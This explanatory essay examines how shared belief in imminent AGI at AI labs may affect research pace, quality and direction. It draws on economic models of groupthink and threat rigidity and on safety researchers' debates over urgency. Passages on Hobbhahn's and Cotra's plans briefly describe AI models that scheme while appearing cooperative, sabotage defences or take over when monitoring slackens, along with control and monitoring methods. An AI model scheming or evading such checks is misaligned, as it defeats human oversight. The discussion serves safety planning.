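# "Feeling the AGI": how shared belief in imminent AI affects research at AI labs

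## What "feeling the AGI" means and why its effect is hard to measure

People at AI companies use the phrase "feeling the AGI" to mean that the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near has sunk in, and that a person plans and works accordingly. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though companies' definitions vary. Many people at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold this belief, and some leaders there have urged staff to feel it as well as think it.

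Whether this helps or harms their research is an open question. A researcher who expects AGI in three years might work faster, skip checks, move to a question that matters more, or burn out. Risk awareness, which means knowing the harms advanced AI could cause and treating them as relevant to one's own work, has equally unclear effects. It could lead a lab to do safety research, or to try to stay ahead of rivals it considers careless. No known study isolates the effect of such beliefs on what a lab produces, so the evidence is indirect.

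### Where the phrase comes from

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, made the phrase popular. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that "feel the AGI" was his constant refrain, and that he led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party. For a leadership retreat in 2023, they wrote, he commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue what people want, and set it on fire. *Fortune* (2025) wrote of "campfire chants", which seems to merge the chanting at the party with the burning at the retreat.

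Hao's later book, *Empire of AI*, reports that Sutskever told his team in 2023 that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI, because governments would want the technology badly enough to endanger the scientists (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*). One researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who thought AGI would bring about "literally a rapture". In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao speaks of "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley. These stories are good evidence that one very senior scientist held the belief intensely and made a ritual of it, but they don't establish how many of his colleagues shared it, since people will chant at a party half in jest, or whether anyone's experiments went better or worse.

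The phrase soon became common slang. OpenAI's head of sales named her team "AGI Sherpas", according to Fortune. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that trying the model GPT-4.5 had been a "feel the AGI" moment for testers. BGR noted that only weeks earlier he had told the public to cut its expectations a hundredfold.

### A forecast, a judgement of stakes and a feeling

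The slang runs together three things that can come apart:

- a forecast, that AGI will arrive soon (people in the field call such an estimate their "timelines", and short timelines mean within a few years);
- a judgement of stakes, that AGI could go very badly;
- a feeling, such as urgency, awe or dread.

Sometimes they occur together. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and privately express fear, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. But people who use the phrase disagree about which of them it names. In a LessWrong discussion, *What is the best / most proper definition of “Feeling the AGI” there is?*, one participant took it to mean grasping the consequences, which meant picturing trillions of autonomous agents covering the Earth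 with factories rather than a better chatbot and some lost call-centre jobs. Another thought it meant keeping the prospect in mind, since plenty of people will agree, when reminded, that AI is likely to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and then go back to twenty-year plans that assume it won't. A more critical participant used the phrase for people who have picked up the belief that AGI is near from those around them without looking at the evidence.

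For the study of research work the salience reading is probably the most useful, because it predicts something one could observe: plans change.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the gap between forecast and feeling in a May 2023 essay. He had worked on AI risk for years and expected in the abstract that language models would improve fast, but he still felt surprised when he tried the newest ones. He wrote of people he had met in the field that "their head was convinced, but not their gut." He thinks this is a mistake that people can correct, and he bases his argument on probability theory. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so the chance of her probability ever growing *k*-fold is at most 1/*k*. Someone who now gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance should see at most a 50% chance of ever raising that estimate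 to 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 10%.

So if researchers can tell in advance that the next model will leave them much more alarmed, either the probability they state today is too low or something other than their forecast is changing. Carlsmith allows that a person who thinks the danger begins only once AGI exists can reasonably expect to grow more worried as AGI approaches, and to relax later if all goes well. The limits above still apply to that person. A survey question about the year AGI will arrive would therefore have missed most of what changed in Carlsmith.

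Sutskever's own views show that these parts can change separately. In 2023 he thought AGI was imminent, according to people who knew his thinking. By November 2025 he had founded another company, Safe Superintelligence, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away and that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He still thought the stakes were high, and said the whole problem is the power. But he had become doubtful about the feeling. "It's very hard to feel the AGI," he said, comparing it to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail, and he thought most people who work on AI could not do it either. Hieu Pham of OpenAI seems to have changed in the opposite direction, from knowing to feeling. Axios reported that he wrote in February 2026 that he could "finally feel the existential threat" from AI.

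Even the forecast that AGI is near has become less precise. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Two colleagues who expect AI to do the same things next year may therefore disagree about whether AGI is near, and one of them may say it is already here.

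### One conviction, different research

A researcher who expects AGI soon, believes the stakes are high and feels strongly about both could be moved to work on either capabilities or safety. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research aims to keep them from causing harm, including harm their makers did not intend.

Sutskever's belief in imminent AGI fed both his capabilities work and his concern about safety. According to passages from Hao's reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, he had spent most of his time on capabilities, but by the summer of 2023 he was spending half of it on safety. He struck people around him as "both boomer and doomer", more excited and more afraid than before. He thought Altman's conduct was slowing the research and also ruining the chance of sound decisions about safety.

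Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment safety team with Sutskever, used the slogan to urge caution. When he resigned in May 2024, he told employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity their work called for (Fortune, 2024). The sales team's Sherpas had taken a different lesson from the same idea. Over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on the industry to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

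Which way a person leans usually depends on some further belief. If she thinks somebody will build AGI soon regardless, she may conclude that the most careful lab should build it first. If she thinks the leading labs could agree to slow down, the same forecast and fear are reasons for restraint. Willison (2023), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog, thought Hao and Warzel's article strongly supported the theory that this kind of disagreement, over speed to market versus safety, led to the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in 2023.

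Measuring the average effect can therefore miss real changes. If half the staff respond to their conviction by moving towards faster model development and the other half by moving towards safety work, the average change in direction is roughly zero, even though everyone's work has changed.

### Pace, quality and direction

"Research productivity" also combines three measures that are better kept separate: pace (how fast results come), quality (how often they are right), and direction (whether the questions matter).

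A hypothetical team publishes four findings a year, three of which hold up when others repeat the work. The team becomes convinced that AGI is eighteen months away, stops rerunning its experiments, and publishes six findings the next year, but still only three hold up. Its output has risen by half, while the share that holds up has fallen from 75% to 50%, and other teams now have three wrong findings a year to build on instead of one. A manager who counts papers would call this a success, and might be right if the team had also moved from a minor question to an urgent one.

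In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student named Nathan described how the arguments about AI risk, which he already accepted, became vivid to him around the same time as his own mortality. His motivation to work fell sharply. He postponed exams, ran his student group badly and thought less clearly. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely, and he judged that his opinions on AI safety had improved somewhat, but not enough to make up for the harm. He had a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time, and he warned readers against generalising from him. His account is useful mainly because his stated beliefs stayed about the same while the feeling changed, which suggests that the feeling can affect work even when a person's forecast doesn't change.

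### Why comparing believers with sceptics does not settle it

Comparing the output of researchers who feel the AGI with that of researchers who don't wouldn't be enough to show that the belief affects output. If the believers produced more, there would be at least three other possible explanations for the difference.

Someone who thinks AGI is near has an obvious reason to join a frontier lab, and the lab has reasons to want ambitious people, so believers may have been more productive before they arrived. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises because of who joins or stays in a group, not because the group changed them. Departures also contribute to it. Leike and Coxon left, and according to Hetzner and Ivanova, so did many safety specialists who shared Sutskever's outlook. A survey of current employees leaves out people who left because of their beliefs, so it misses some of the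 largest effects of those beliefs.

Selection can also hide a benefit. If a lab hires people who are either exceptionally able or exceptionally committed, its most committed staff will look less able on average than their colleagues, even if commitment and ability are unrelated in the general population.

Reverse causation makes the effect hard to measure, because fast progress causes belief and may also result from it. Carlsmith describes people becoming more worried after each new model, and Altman's testers felt the AGI because they had tried GPT-4.5. Sutskever told Patel that AI does not yet feel powerful to the people building it because it makes mistakes, and predicted that labs would become "much more paranoid" about safety once it feels powerful. A team whose models have just improved a lot will therefore tend to score high on both output and belief, whichever came first.

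ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 also set off a rush of funding, which brought more computing power and more staff. More recently, AI tools have been doing part of the research, as the OpenAI post that Kahn reported describes. These confounders affect both belief in AGI and research output, so each could produce growth in output that looks like an effect of belief. The usual remedy is to compare teams with equal budgets, but investors may give more to a company whose leaders sound sure that AGI is near. In that case, belief affects research partly through funding, and comparing teams with equal budgets leaves out that part of the effect.

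Shared belief also creates a statistical problem. If researchers copy their timelines from colleagues, three hundred of them provide far less evidence than three hundred independent observations would. Suppose six labs have fifty respondents each, conviction varies only between labs, and 30% of the variation in output is also between labs. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.3, or 15.7, which leaves the equivalent of about nineteen independent respondents.

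### What an ideal test would look like

An ideal test would assign conviction at random to whole teams, because colleagues talk, and the teams would have the same computing power, tools, pay and kind of project. It would also vary the forecast, the stakes and the feeling separately. Each could be raised or left alone, which makes eight combinations, so ten teams per combination would require eighty comparable teams, probably more than any one lab could supply. To measure quality, outside researchers would rerun a sample of the results without knowing which combination each team had been assigned. The direction of research would take longest to judge, because a panel would have to wait several years before deciding which questions had mattered.

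An experimenter cannot assign people a sincere belief that AGI is close. Lying to some teams about how close it is would be unethical, and unlikely to work on people who follow the subject for a living. A more realistic experiment would use demonstrations, which already change people's minds. Sutskever's advice for making AGI imaginable was "You've got to be showing the thing". A lab could show its strongest unreleased model to different teams in a random order, some weeks apart, and track their work in between. The teams would have to watch the model without using it, because otherwise they would gain a better tool along with a stronger belief. The demonstrations would also have to be close enough together that news of the model did not reach the waiting teams first. In so short a time, the experiment could detect a change in the pace of research but would be unlikely to detect a change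 in its direction.

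## Formal models of shared belief in organisations

Economists have modelled what should happen when colleagues share a strong belief, though none of them had AI labs in mind. These models cannot give the size of an effect in a real lab, but they help identify which assumptions the effect depends on.

### Why agreement brings effort and fewer experiments

The economist Eric Van den Steen's 2010 paper *Culture Clash* treats a company's culture as the beliefs and values its members share. He wanted to predict what happens when two companies merge and people agree within each company but not across the two. He predicts that people in a company with shared beliefs and values will delegate more, monitor less, be more satisfied, work harder, coordinate faster, communicate more and lobby colleagues less. He also predicts that they will experiment less and gather less information.

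His models assume that people can disagree even when they have seen the same evidence, and that each judges decisions by their own beliefs. In a hypothetical example, Ana manages Ben, who must choose between two ways of training a model. Ana is 80% sure that method A is better. If Ben agrees, she thinks he has an 80% chance of choosing correctly and has little reason to supervise him. If Ben is 80% sure of method B, he will choose B, which Ana thinks has only a 20% chance of being right, so she will want to make the decision herself or watch him closely.

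The same reasoning applies to effort. Suppose extra hours produce results only if the team is using the better method. Ben then expects his extra hours to produce four times as much when the team uses the method he believes in.

Now suppose that a test can pick out the better method 90% of the time. If Ana and Ben agree on A, they expect to be right 80% of the time without the test and 90% with it, a gain of 10 percentage points. If they disagree and the decision is Ben's, Ana expects him to be right 20% of the time without the test and 90% with it, because a result in favour of A would change his mind. That is a gain of 70 points, so she values the test seven times as highly as when they agree. People often run experiments to convince a colleague, and a team that already agrees doesn't have this reason to run them.

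Stronger agreement can remove the other reasons as well. If the whole team is 95% sure of A, the test is worth nothing to them, because even a result against A would leave them 68% sure of it. Given that belief, they are right to skip it. But suppose they reached 95% partly by listening to one another, and a well-informed outsider would say 60%. By the outsider's estimate, following the test's result would raise the team's chance of being right from 60% to 90%.

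The model predicts effects on pace fairly clearly and effects on quality much less clearly. In the model, a shared belief makes people work harder and coordinate faster whether or not it is true. How much the missing experiments matter depends on calibration, or how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right, and the model takes that confidence as given. Data on companies with strong cultures could be used to test these predictions.

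What people agree about also matters. Ana trusts Ben because he would make the same choice she would, and a shared forecast of AGI in three years does not guarantee that. If half of a lab's staff think the lab must build AGI first and the other half think it must slow down, Van den Steen's reasoning predicts close monitoring and a lot of internal politics, even though everyone expects AGI at the same time.

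### How colleagues come to agree

Van den Steen's companion paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), explains agreement by hiring and shared experience. A manager prefers to hire people who will do what she considers right, and applicants prefer an employer whose decisions they expect to approve of. Once people work together, they see the same projects succeed and fail, so their beliefs move in the same direction. Neither process requires anyone to pressure anyone else, so a lab could become nearly unanimous about AGI just because sceptics applied elsewhere and everyone who joined watched the same models improve.

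Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse how shared beliefs give rise to social norms, and why people may enforce a norm that goes against their own beliefs. An organisation's norms can therefore drift away from what its members think. They expect such norms to be more likely in attractive organisations, which would include any lab that far more people want to join than it can hire. Public displays of conviction at such a lab may therefore not reflect private beliefs. For example, a researcher might tease a colleague for planning a ten-year project while privately having a ten-year plan of her own.

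### When one person's denial spreads to others

In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) asks when ignoring bad news is contagious. He studies groups whose members fool themselves, unlike the people in Van den Steen's account, who can be wrong but don't deceive themselves. His examples include NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the energy company Enron, and the banks that held on to mortgage securities in 2008.

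In the basic model, the members of a group work on a joint project, and each decides whether to put in effort at a cost *c*. Before deciding, they all see the same news. With probability *q* the news is good and effort is worth θH. Otherwise it is bad and effort is worth only θL. A fraction α of each member's payoff depends on her own effort and the rest, 1 − α, on the average effort of her colleagues. A member who knew only the odds would work, but one who knew the news was bad would not.

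The model makes the unusual assumption that people enjoy hope and suffer dread while they wait for the outcome, and a number *s* measures how much these feelings matter to them. This gives them a motive to treat bad news as good by explaining it away or not thinking about it, which takes a small mental effort *m*. People who do this go on working when they should stop. They are not completely naive, because someone who knows that she tends to explain away bad news will discount her own optimism.

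Bénabou deliberately leaves the usual explanations for herd behaviour out of his model. People have no private information for others to infer from their actions, and one person's effort doesn't make a colleague's more productive. Colleagues affect one another's thinking only because one person's mistakes can make bad news better or worse for the others.

If effort still helps after bad news (θL above zero), colleagues who ignore the news and keep working make a realist better off. Their denial makes the truth easier for her to bear, so she has less reason to deny it herself. If effort after bad news does harm (θL below zero), colleagues who keep working make her prospects worse. The truth is then harder to bear, and denial is more tempting. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

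For a group to be able to settle into either shared realism or shared denial, the damage that colleagues do must be large enough:

(1 − *q*)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side measures how strongly a member is drawn to believe good news, whatever her colleagues do. The right side measures the harm her colleagues cause her by continuing despite bad news, which she can avoid facing if she denies the news.

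Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good news has a 90% chance, and that effort costs 1 and is worth 10 after good news and −5 after bad news. If 80% of a member's payoff depends on her colleagues, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 4, so the condition holds. If only 20% does, the right side falls to 1, so the condition fails and the group has a single outcome for any given *s*.

Bénabou's formulas also imply that a group can greatly change how its members respond to bad news. With the same numbers, no discounting of the future and a negligible cost of denial, a person working alone would face bad news as long as *s* is below 0.6. In the group where 80% depends on colleagues, realism can last only if *s* is below 0.20, and denial can last whenever *s* is above 0.16. Between 0.16 and 0.20 either is stable, so chance events in a group's past could decide which one it ends up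 with. Someone whose *s* is 0.3 would be a realist on her own but a denier in this group, even if her character and the evidence stayed the same.

### What counts as bad news at an AI lab

Whether this applies to a frontier lab depends on which news its staff want to avoid. If the news is that progress has stalled and AGI is decades away, staff who ignore it will keep building somewhat better models, which probably still helps the company and their colleagues. Denial should then be self-limiting, unless the company has borrowed or committed so much money that carrying on could ruin it.

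If the news is instead that the lab's next model is dangerous, everyone who carries on adds to a danger that everyone else shares, so denial should spread. Bénabou expects collective delusion above all where a new and complex technology combines a large likely gain with a small chance of disaster, and where people have few ways out. Employees with unsold shares and skills that only a few companies want would find it hard to leave. Even people with excellent job offers have limited exits in this case, because leaving a lab protects their savings from its mistakes but does not protect them from a catastrophe that reaches everyone.

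In the model, worse news can make a group either more or less realistic. In the example above, if the loss from carrying on doubles from 5 to 10, denial can last only when *s* is above about 0.19, so a group at 0.17 cannot stay in denial. But if people's fates are tied closely enough, or they were very confident to begin with, a more frightening prospect can drive a previously realistic group into denial. Showing a lab's staff more alarming evidence therefore may not make them more realistic.

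A worker can lose her job because a manager was too optimistic, whereas an over-optimistic worker who puts in extra hours does the manager little harm. When this imbalance is large, Bénabou finds that whether the manager accepts or denies bad news depends on the manager alone, and that the workers follow. If that holds at AI labs, how a chief scientist responds to an unwelcome result should affect the staff's beliefs far more than the staff's views affect the chief scientist. The sorting account also predicts that leaders and staff will have similar beliefs, but because like-minded people joined. A change of leader could help distinguish the two accounts, since denial can spread among existing staff, while sorting takes years of hiring.

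Shared optimism can also be valuable, and Bénabou uses θL to distinguish this "group morale" from groupthink. If θL is +2 instead of the −5 above, the share that depends on colleagues is still 80%, and *s* is 0.05, then after bad news a member would lose 1 by working and gain only about 0.4, so she stops. If all of them kept working, each would gain about 2.1 for the same loss. They would be better off if they could all ignore the news, but at this value of *s* they all face it. When θL is zero or negative, shared denial always makes the group worse off on average, judged before the news arrives. One reason is that people who know they would have explained away a bad result can't fully trust a good one.

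A group at risk of harmful denial would want, in advance, to protect people who bring bad news. Bénabou shows that once the news arrives, its members may all prefer not to listen, even when committing beforehand to listen would have made them better off. He suggests arrangements that are hard to undo, such as whistle-blower protections and appointed devil's advocates. A lab could similarly decide, before running tests, which results will stop a project.

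People can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. In another version of the model, nobody distorts anything, but people prefer to learn their fate later rather than sooner. Ignorance then spreads when colleagues' ignorance adds enough to the risks a person bears. At a lab, this would mean that everyone puts off ordering a dangerous-capability test.

The evidence for the parts of the model is better than the evidence for the whole. Bénabou cites experiments in which people learned how they ranked on an IQ test and responded less to bad news than the laws of probability require. He also cites a study in which managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy houses at the top of the market, which suggests that they were themselves optimistic about housing. For organisations, however, he relied on case studies and official inquiries, and wrote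 that there was not yet any formal study of motivated thinking across a firm or market.

The model is also a poor fit for people who fear AGI. The people in it deny bad news because it hurts, and they would never replace good news with bad. So it can explain a lab that ignores danger, but not one in which colleagues talk each other into expecting catastrophe. In a footnote, Bénabou mentions a version for people who dread disappointment more than they enjoy hope, which would lead to collective "defensive pessimism", but he considers it less relevant in practice. That version would cover a researcher who, to avoid later disappointment, told herself that everything was lost.

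### What groups do when they feel threatened

An older theory starts from people who accept that a threat is real. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations all react to threats in a similar way. They take in less information through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people at higher levels. Both changes push them towards what they have practised most. A threat here is an outside event from which people expect harm to their vital interests, the definition Amabile and Conti (1999) used when they applied the theory to a company that was laying off staff.

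Staw and colleagues' thesis is verbal rather than mathematical, and they assembled it from earlier research instead of collecting new data. It fits a recognisable situation at an AI lab, in which a rival releases a stronger model, a director takes over the choice of experiments, people stop reading outside their specialty, and the team does more of what it already does best. A capabilities team would probably do a larger training run, and a safety team might repeat a familiar evaluation. Results may come faster because nobody is learning a new method, but the direction of research suffers if the familiar method cannot deal with the threat.

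Staw and his co-authors considered both helpful and harmful consequences of rigidity. Whether it helps depends largely on how new the threat is. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review written for emergency managers, concludes that habitual responses sometimes work but often fail against a large, unforeseen threat. A well-drilled response helps when a password is stolen, but nobody has one for the arrival of AGI.

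Later research supports the thesis in part. The study closest to this subject is Asija and Ringov's *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*. They followed firms over time and used a quasi-natural experiment, an outside event that affects some firms and not others, much as an experimental treatment would. The threat of losing knowledge made firms' research less dynamic, but only under some conditions, and other firms stayed adaptable. Fear of losing know-how is much narrower than fear of AGI, so the study is best read as evidence that threats can make research, as well as management, more rigid.

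Other work makes the prediction less certain. Prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk, implies that people who expect a loss often gamble to avoid it, which is nearly the opposite of falling back on habit. *Organizational actions in response to threats and opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) therefore separated the aspects of a threat that matter in each theory before testing how companies respond. A frontier lab could face both aspects at once if it expected to lose its lead and also felt it was losing control of events. It could then plausibly place a huge bet on a very familiar method.

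A sense of control seems to matter a good deal in how organisations respond to a new technology. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a research digest from the business school ESCP, describes evidence that established companies can free up resources for a new technology when their managers see it as a gain and feel in control. This partly contradicts earlier work by Clark Gilbert, who linked freeing up resources to a sense of threat. Setting up a separate unit also encouraged experimentation, because people there felt freer and had more to gain. Two labs that expect AGI at the same time might therefore react in opposite ways if staff at one see it as something they are making and staff at the other see it as something about to happen to them.

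*Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this literature and still called for researchers to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions. After more than forty years, the thesis is a reasonable warning about frightened organisations, but it can't predict how any given one will react. Rigidity is also not inevitable, and *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends avoiding it by borrowing practices from high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents, and from crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and question a captain's decision.

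### When is it worth skipping a check?

All of this work bears on whether people will gather less information, but not on whether they should. Suppose a research result has a 15% chance of containing an error that would do 20 units of harm, and a week of checking would certainly find it. Checking then prevents 3 units of harm on average. In normal times a week of the team's work is worth 1 unit, so the team should check. If AGI is imminent, the team might value the week at 4 units because so few are left, and by that estimate it should skip the check.

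| | AGI is imminent | AGI is not imminent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | 4 | 1 |
| Average cost of skipping it | 3 | 3 |
| Result of skipping | saves 1 | loses 2 |

If *p* is the probability that AGI is imminent, skipping checks is worthwhile when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 2, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. Only a strong belief in short timelines can therefore justify less checking. A team just above the threshold, at 70%, expects to gain only 0.1 units by skipping checks, but if the evidence really supported 40%, the expected loss would be 0.8 units.

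A shared belief makes such a mistake larger. If fifty teams form their own estimates, some will arrive at a figure below two-thirds and run their checks, but if they all take 70% from the same persuasive colleague, they will all skip the checks.

The threshold also depends on who bears the losses from errors. Suppose the team bears only half of the 20 units, and the rest falls on other teams that build on the result. The team's average loss from errors is then 1.5, so skipping appears to save it 2.5 if AGI is imminent and to lose it 0.5 if it isn't. It will skip whenever it thinks the probability of imminent AGI is more than one-sixth, although the threshold for the lab as a whole is still two-thirds. A fairly weak belief in short timelines would then be enough to cause too little checking, even without denial or panic.

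The most doubtful assumption is that an error loses the team 20 units whether or not AGI is imminent. People who feel the AGI usually think that the stakes are rising as well as that time is short. If AGI is imminent and an error would lose 40 units, skipping the check loses 6 on average, more than the 4 the check would take. The team should then run the check whatever it believes about timelines. Once the loss from an error under imminent AGI exceeds about 27 units, believing that AGI is near gives the team no reason to skip the check.

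None of the models above allows for a shared belief that leads a team to check its results more. In Van den Steen's model, agreement reduces experiments whatever the team agrees about, but a team could agree that its results are untrustworthy and need repeating. Bénabou's realists respond to bad news by stopping work, whereas a real team could investigate. Threat rigidity comes closest, since a frightened group might fall back on checking if that is its best-practised habit.

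The value of checking a result depends on the kind of error it might contain. A mistaken claim that one training method is 2% more efficient does roughly the same harm whenever AGI arrives, and a lab in a hurry might reasonably let it through. A mistaken finding that a model will not deceive its operators could do far more harm if that model is about to run much of the lab's research. A team that took both the timing and the danger of AGI seriously would probably check fewer efficiency claims and more safety findings, so the number of checks could stay the same while their purpose changed. Safety researchers face a similar trade-off when they debate whether to prefer short projects to long ones, though their choice involves years of work rather than a week.

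## Arguments among AI safety researchers about urgency

AI safety researchers have argued for years about how to work if AGI is close. They argue mostly in essays, comment threads and podcast interviews, which offer reasoning and personal observation and very little measurement. But the better contributions state their premises, and readers can usually find the one that a disagreement depends on.

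### Planning for AGI by 2027

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asked what to tell a lab that sincerely expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI models scheme, pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. His median forecast was that an AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI lab in 2027. He thought even people who expected this later should give his forecast more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan.

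He assumed that there would be no scientific breakthrough in safety, no major treaty or law, and no new kind of AI in the meantime. Under those assumptions, the top two priorities are to prevent anyone from stealing the model and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not scheming successfully.

Hobbhahn sorted research by how directly it serves those goals. In the first layer he put security, testing models, studying scheming, keeping a model's written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring that reasoning and the model's actions, and "control" (methods that limit the damage a model can do even if it is scheming). He put fundamental research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), in the second layer. He wanted fundamental research to continue, but with two or three years left he thought it was too risky to rely on settling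 the fundamentals first.

Given his forecast, he thought labs had too little time to build the safety culture he wanted, which exists today only in militaries, if anywhere. He therefore suggested that leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause, and that labs assume in their planning that they cannot trust most employees' judgement, which probably means restricting what those employees can do.

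The first reply to the essay pointed out that the plan assumes governments will not act in time. The commenter thought this assumption was reasonable, but that it excludes work that could make governments act, such as showing policymakers what dangerous models can do or preparing proposals for when they become alarmed. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and thinks a frightening demonstration could make the US government act would have a very different list of urgent projects.

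A second reply to Hobbhahn questioned whether everything in the first layer was necessary. The commenter argued that if the model's reasoning is readable and people monitor it, they will very probably catch the first research AI if it schemes. A lab with weaker security than Hobbhahn wanted could also avoid disaster, if only by luck. This is a serious objection to a plan for a short deadline, because each item wrongly treated as essential takes people away from work on the others.

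### What to do before "crunch time"

In February 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had led technical safety grant-making at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a related plan on the podcast of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The plan is for "crunch time", which she defines as the period when AI is rapidly automating AI research and there may be only 12 months left before some system is too powerful for anyone to control. Labs would then move much of their AI labour from improving AI to protective work, such as making the next generation of models trustworthy, patching software flaws and preparing for engineered pandemics. She sees some version of this in the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

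The plan depends on demanding assumptions. The window has to last at least six months or a year even without a deliberate slowdown, and people have to notice it approaching. The AIs also have to be good at more than AI research. If they are brilliant at making models learn faster but poor at everything else, a lab could know what was happening throughout the window and still get no useful help from them.

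Expecting AGI soon can be a reason to start slow work now. Cotra argues that only quick projects will be worth starting during crunch time, but before then she would favour long projects that AIs will probably be bad at, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. Hobbhahn similarly argues that some of the computer security defences a lab will need when AI takes over its research take years to build, so the lab has to start on them before they feel necessary.

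The obvious objection is that a lab would be asking a possibly treacherous AI to make AI safe. Cotra accepts this and thinks the problem is wider, because an AI that wanted power would also have a reason to sabotage pandemic defences. She is fairly hopeful that control methods can get useful work out of early systems. But checking everything the AIs do slows the work down, and checking less gives them a chance to take over.

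She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because labs will not redirect enough effort. With the equivalent of 100,000 very able human workers, a lab might assign 100 to safety, because its competitors will be close behind and its published plan contains no figures. She would like labs to raise the share of effort spent on safety steadily beforehand, so that they don't need a huge jump at the end. She also hopes that society will stretch the transition from one year to ten or twenty. Even if a lab's staff all expect crunch time, they may do little for safety when it comes unless the lab has already committed to a figure for safety work.

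### Borrowing from the future

Anna Salamon wrote *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) in response to people who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI risk. She was a long-time leader of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. She describes skipping sleep, running up debts and calling in favours as borrowing from the future, because they raise output for a while but reduce it later. She thinks this makes sense only under certain conditions.

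Giving up other parts of life for an urgent goal makes sense under two conditions. The first is that the time-scale is short enough. Someone trying to get as much as possible done in the next five hours might skip sleep, but someone with a year should sleep normally tonight. The second is that the person knows what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sensibly take a mind-numbing job with long hours, because they know that money will solve the problem. Without that knowledge, broadly useful things such as curiosity, friendships and wide reading are more likely to help than whatever the person would gain by giving them up.

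Salamon would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period for AI came in two years or in more than thirty. For all she knew, most of the people exhausting themselves on one approach might contribute as much over five years by building their general abilities instead. This conclusion depended less on her timelines than on her view that nobody had an accurate picture of how to make AI safe.

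The best reply to Salamon uses her own second condition. Hobbhahn's first layer contains jobs that people already know how to do, such as building and testing monitors for a model's behaviour, and some temporary sacrifice could be worthwhile for those. Salamon allowed for this. She favoured obvious experiments and thought the few people with unusually good plans had a better case for overwork, though she had doubts even there. Her argument is strongest for researchers who are still looking for the right question. A commenter on another essay wrote that people who feel urgency in such work start from any result they can imagine being useful and work backwards, so their first idea limits what they can find.

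An emergency can also have nearly the opposite effect, acting as a wake-up call. Salamon had heard of people who came close to death and then dropped habits and obligations that no longer made sense to them. A researcher who responds to AI risk in this way might swap a predictable project for one that could teach her something new. To distinguish this from borrowing, Salamon suggests checking whether the person's behaviour is unusually good or unusually bad for their long-term abilities. Someone who exercises, studies and can admit an awkward truth has probably had a wake-up call, while someone who lives on stimulants and has no time for textbooks is probably borrowing.

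Campaigners for a pause in AI development disagree about urgency too. One organiser complained that supporters who expect the end within three years move from one quick scheme to the next, hoping a video will go viral, and lose patience with a protest movement that needs three to six years to grow. A critic asked if this meant nobody should work on the scenario where AGI arrives soonest. The organiser replied by asking whether these supporters were working on it or just panicking.

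Another proposal was that people who expect catastrophe around 2027 should commit to "chill out" in 2028 if the world still looks normal. Its author suspected that such forecasts spread partly because they frighten people, and wanted a date on which believers would have to reconsider. The main objection was that a 2028 date would test very few forecasts. One participant said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Others suggested waiting until 2032 or 2034, because the growth of computing power should have slowed by then if AGI has not arrived.

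If 2027 passes without AGI, some people could even become more worried. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2032. If 2028 begins without it, the second figure rises to 40/80, or 50%. If she needs a rest, she should take it now rather than in 2028. Another participant also recommended resting now, with a few people always working at full intensity in case AGI comes early.

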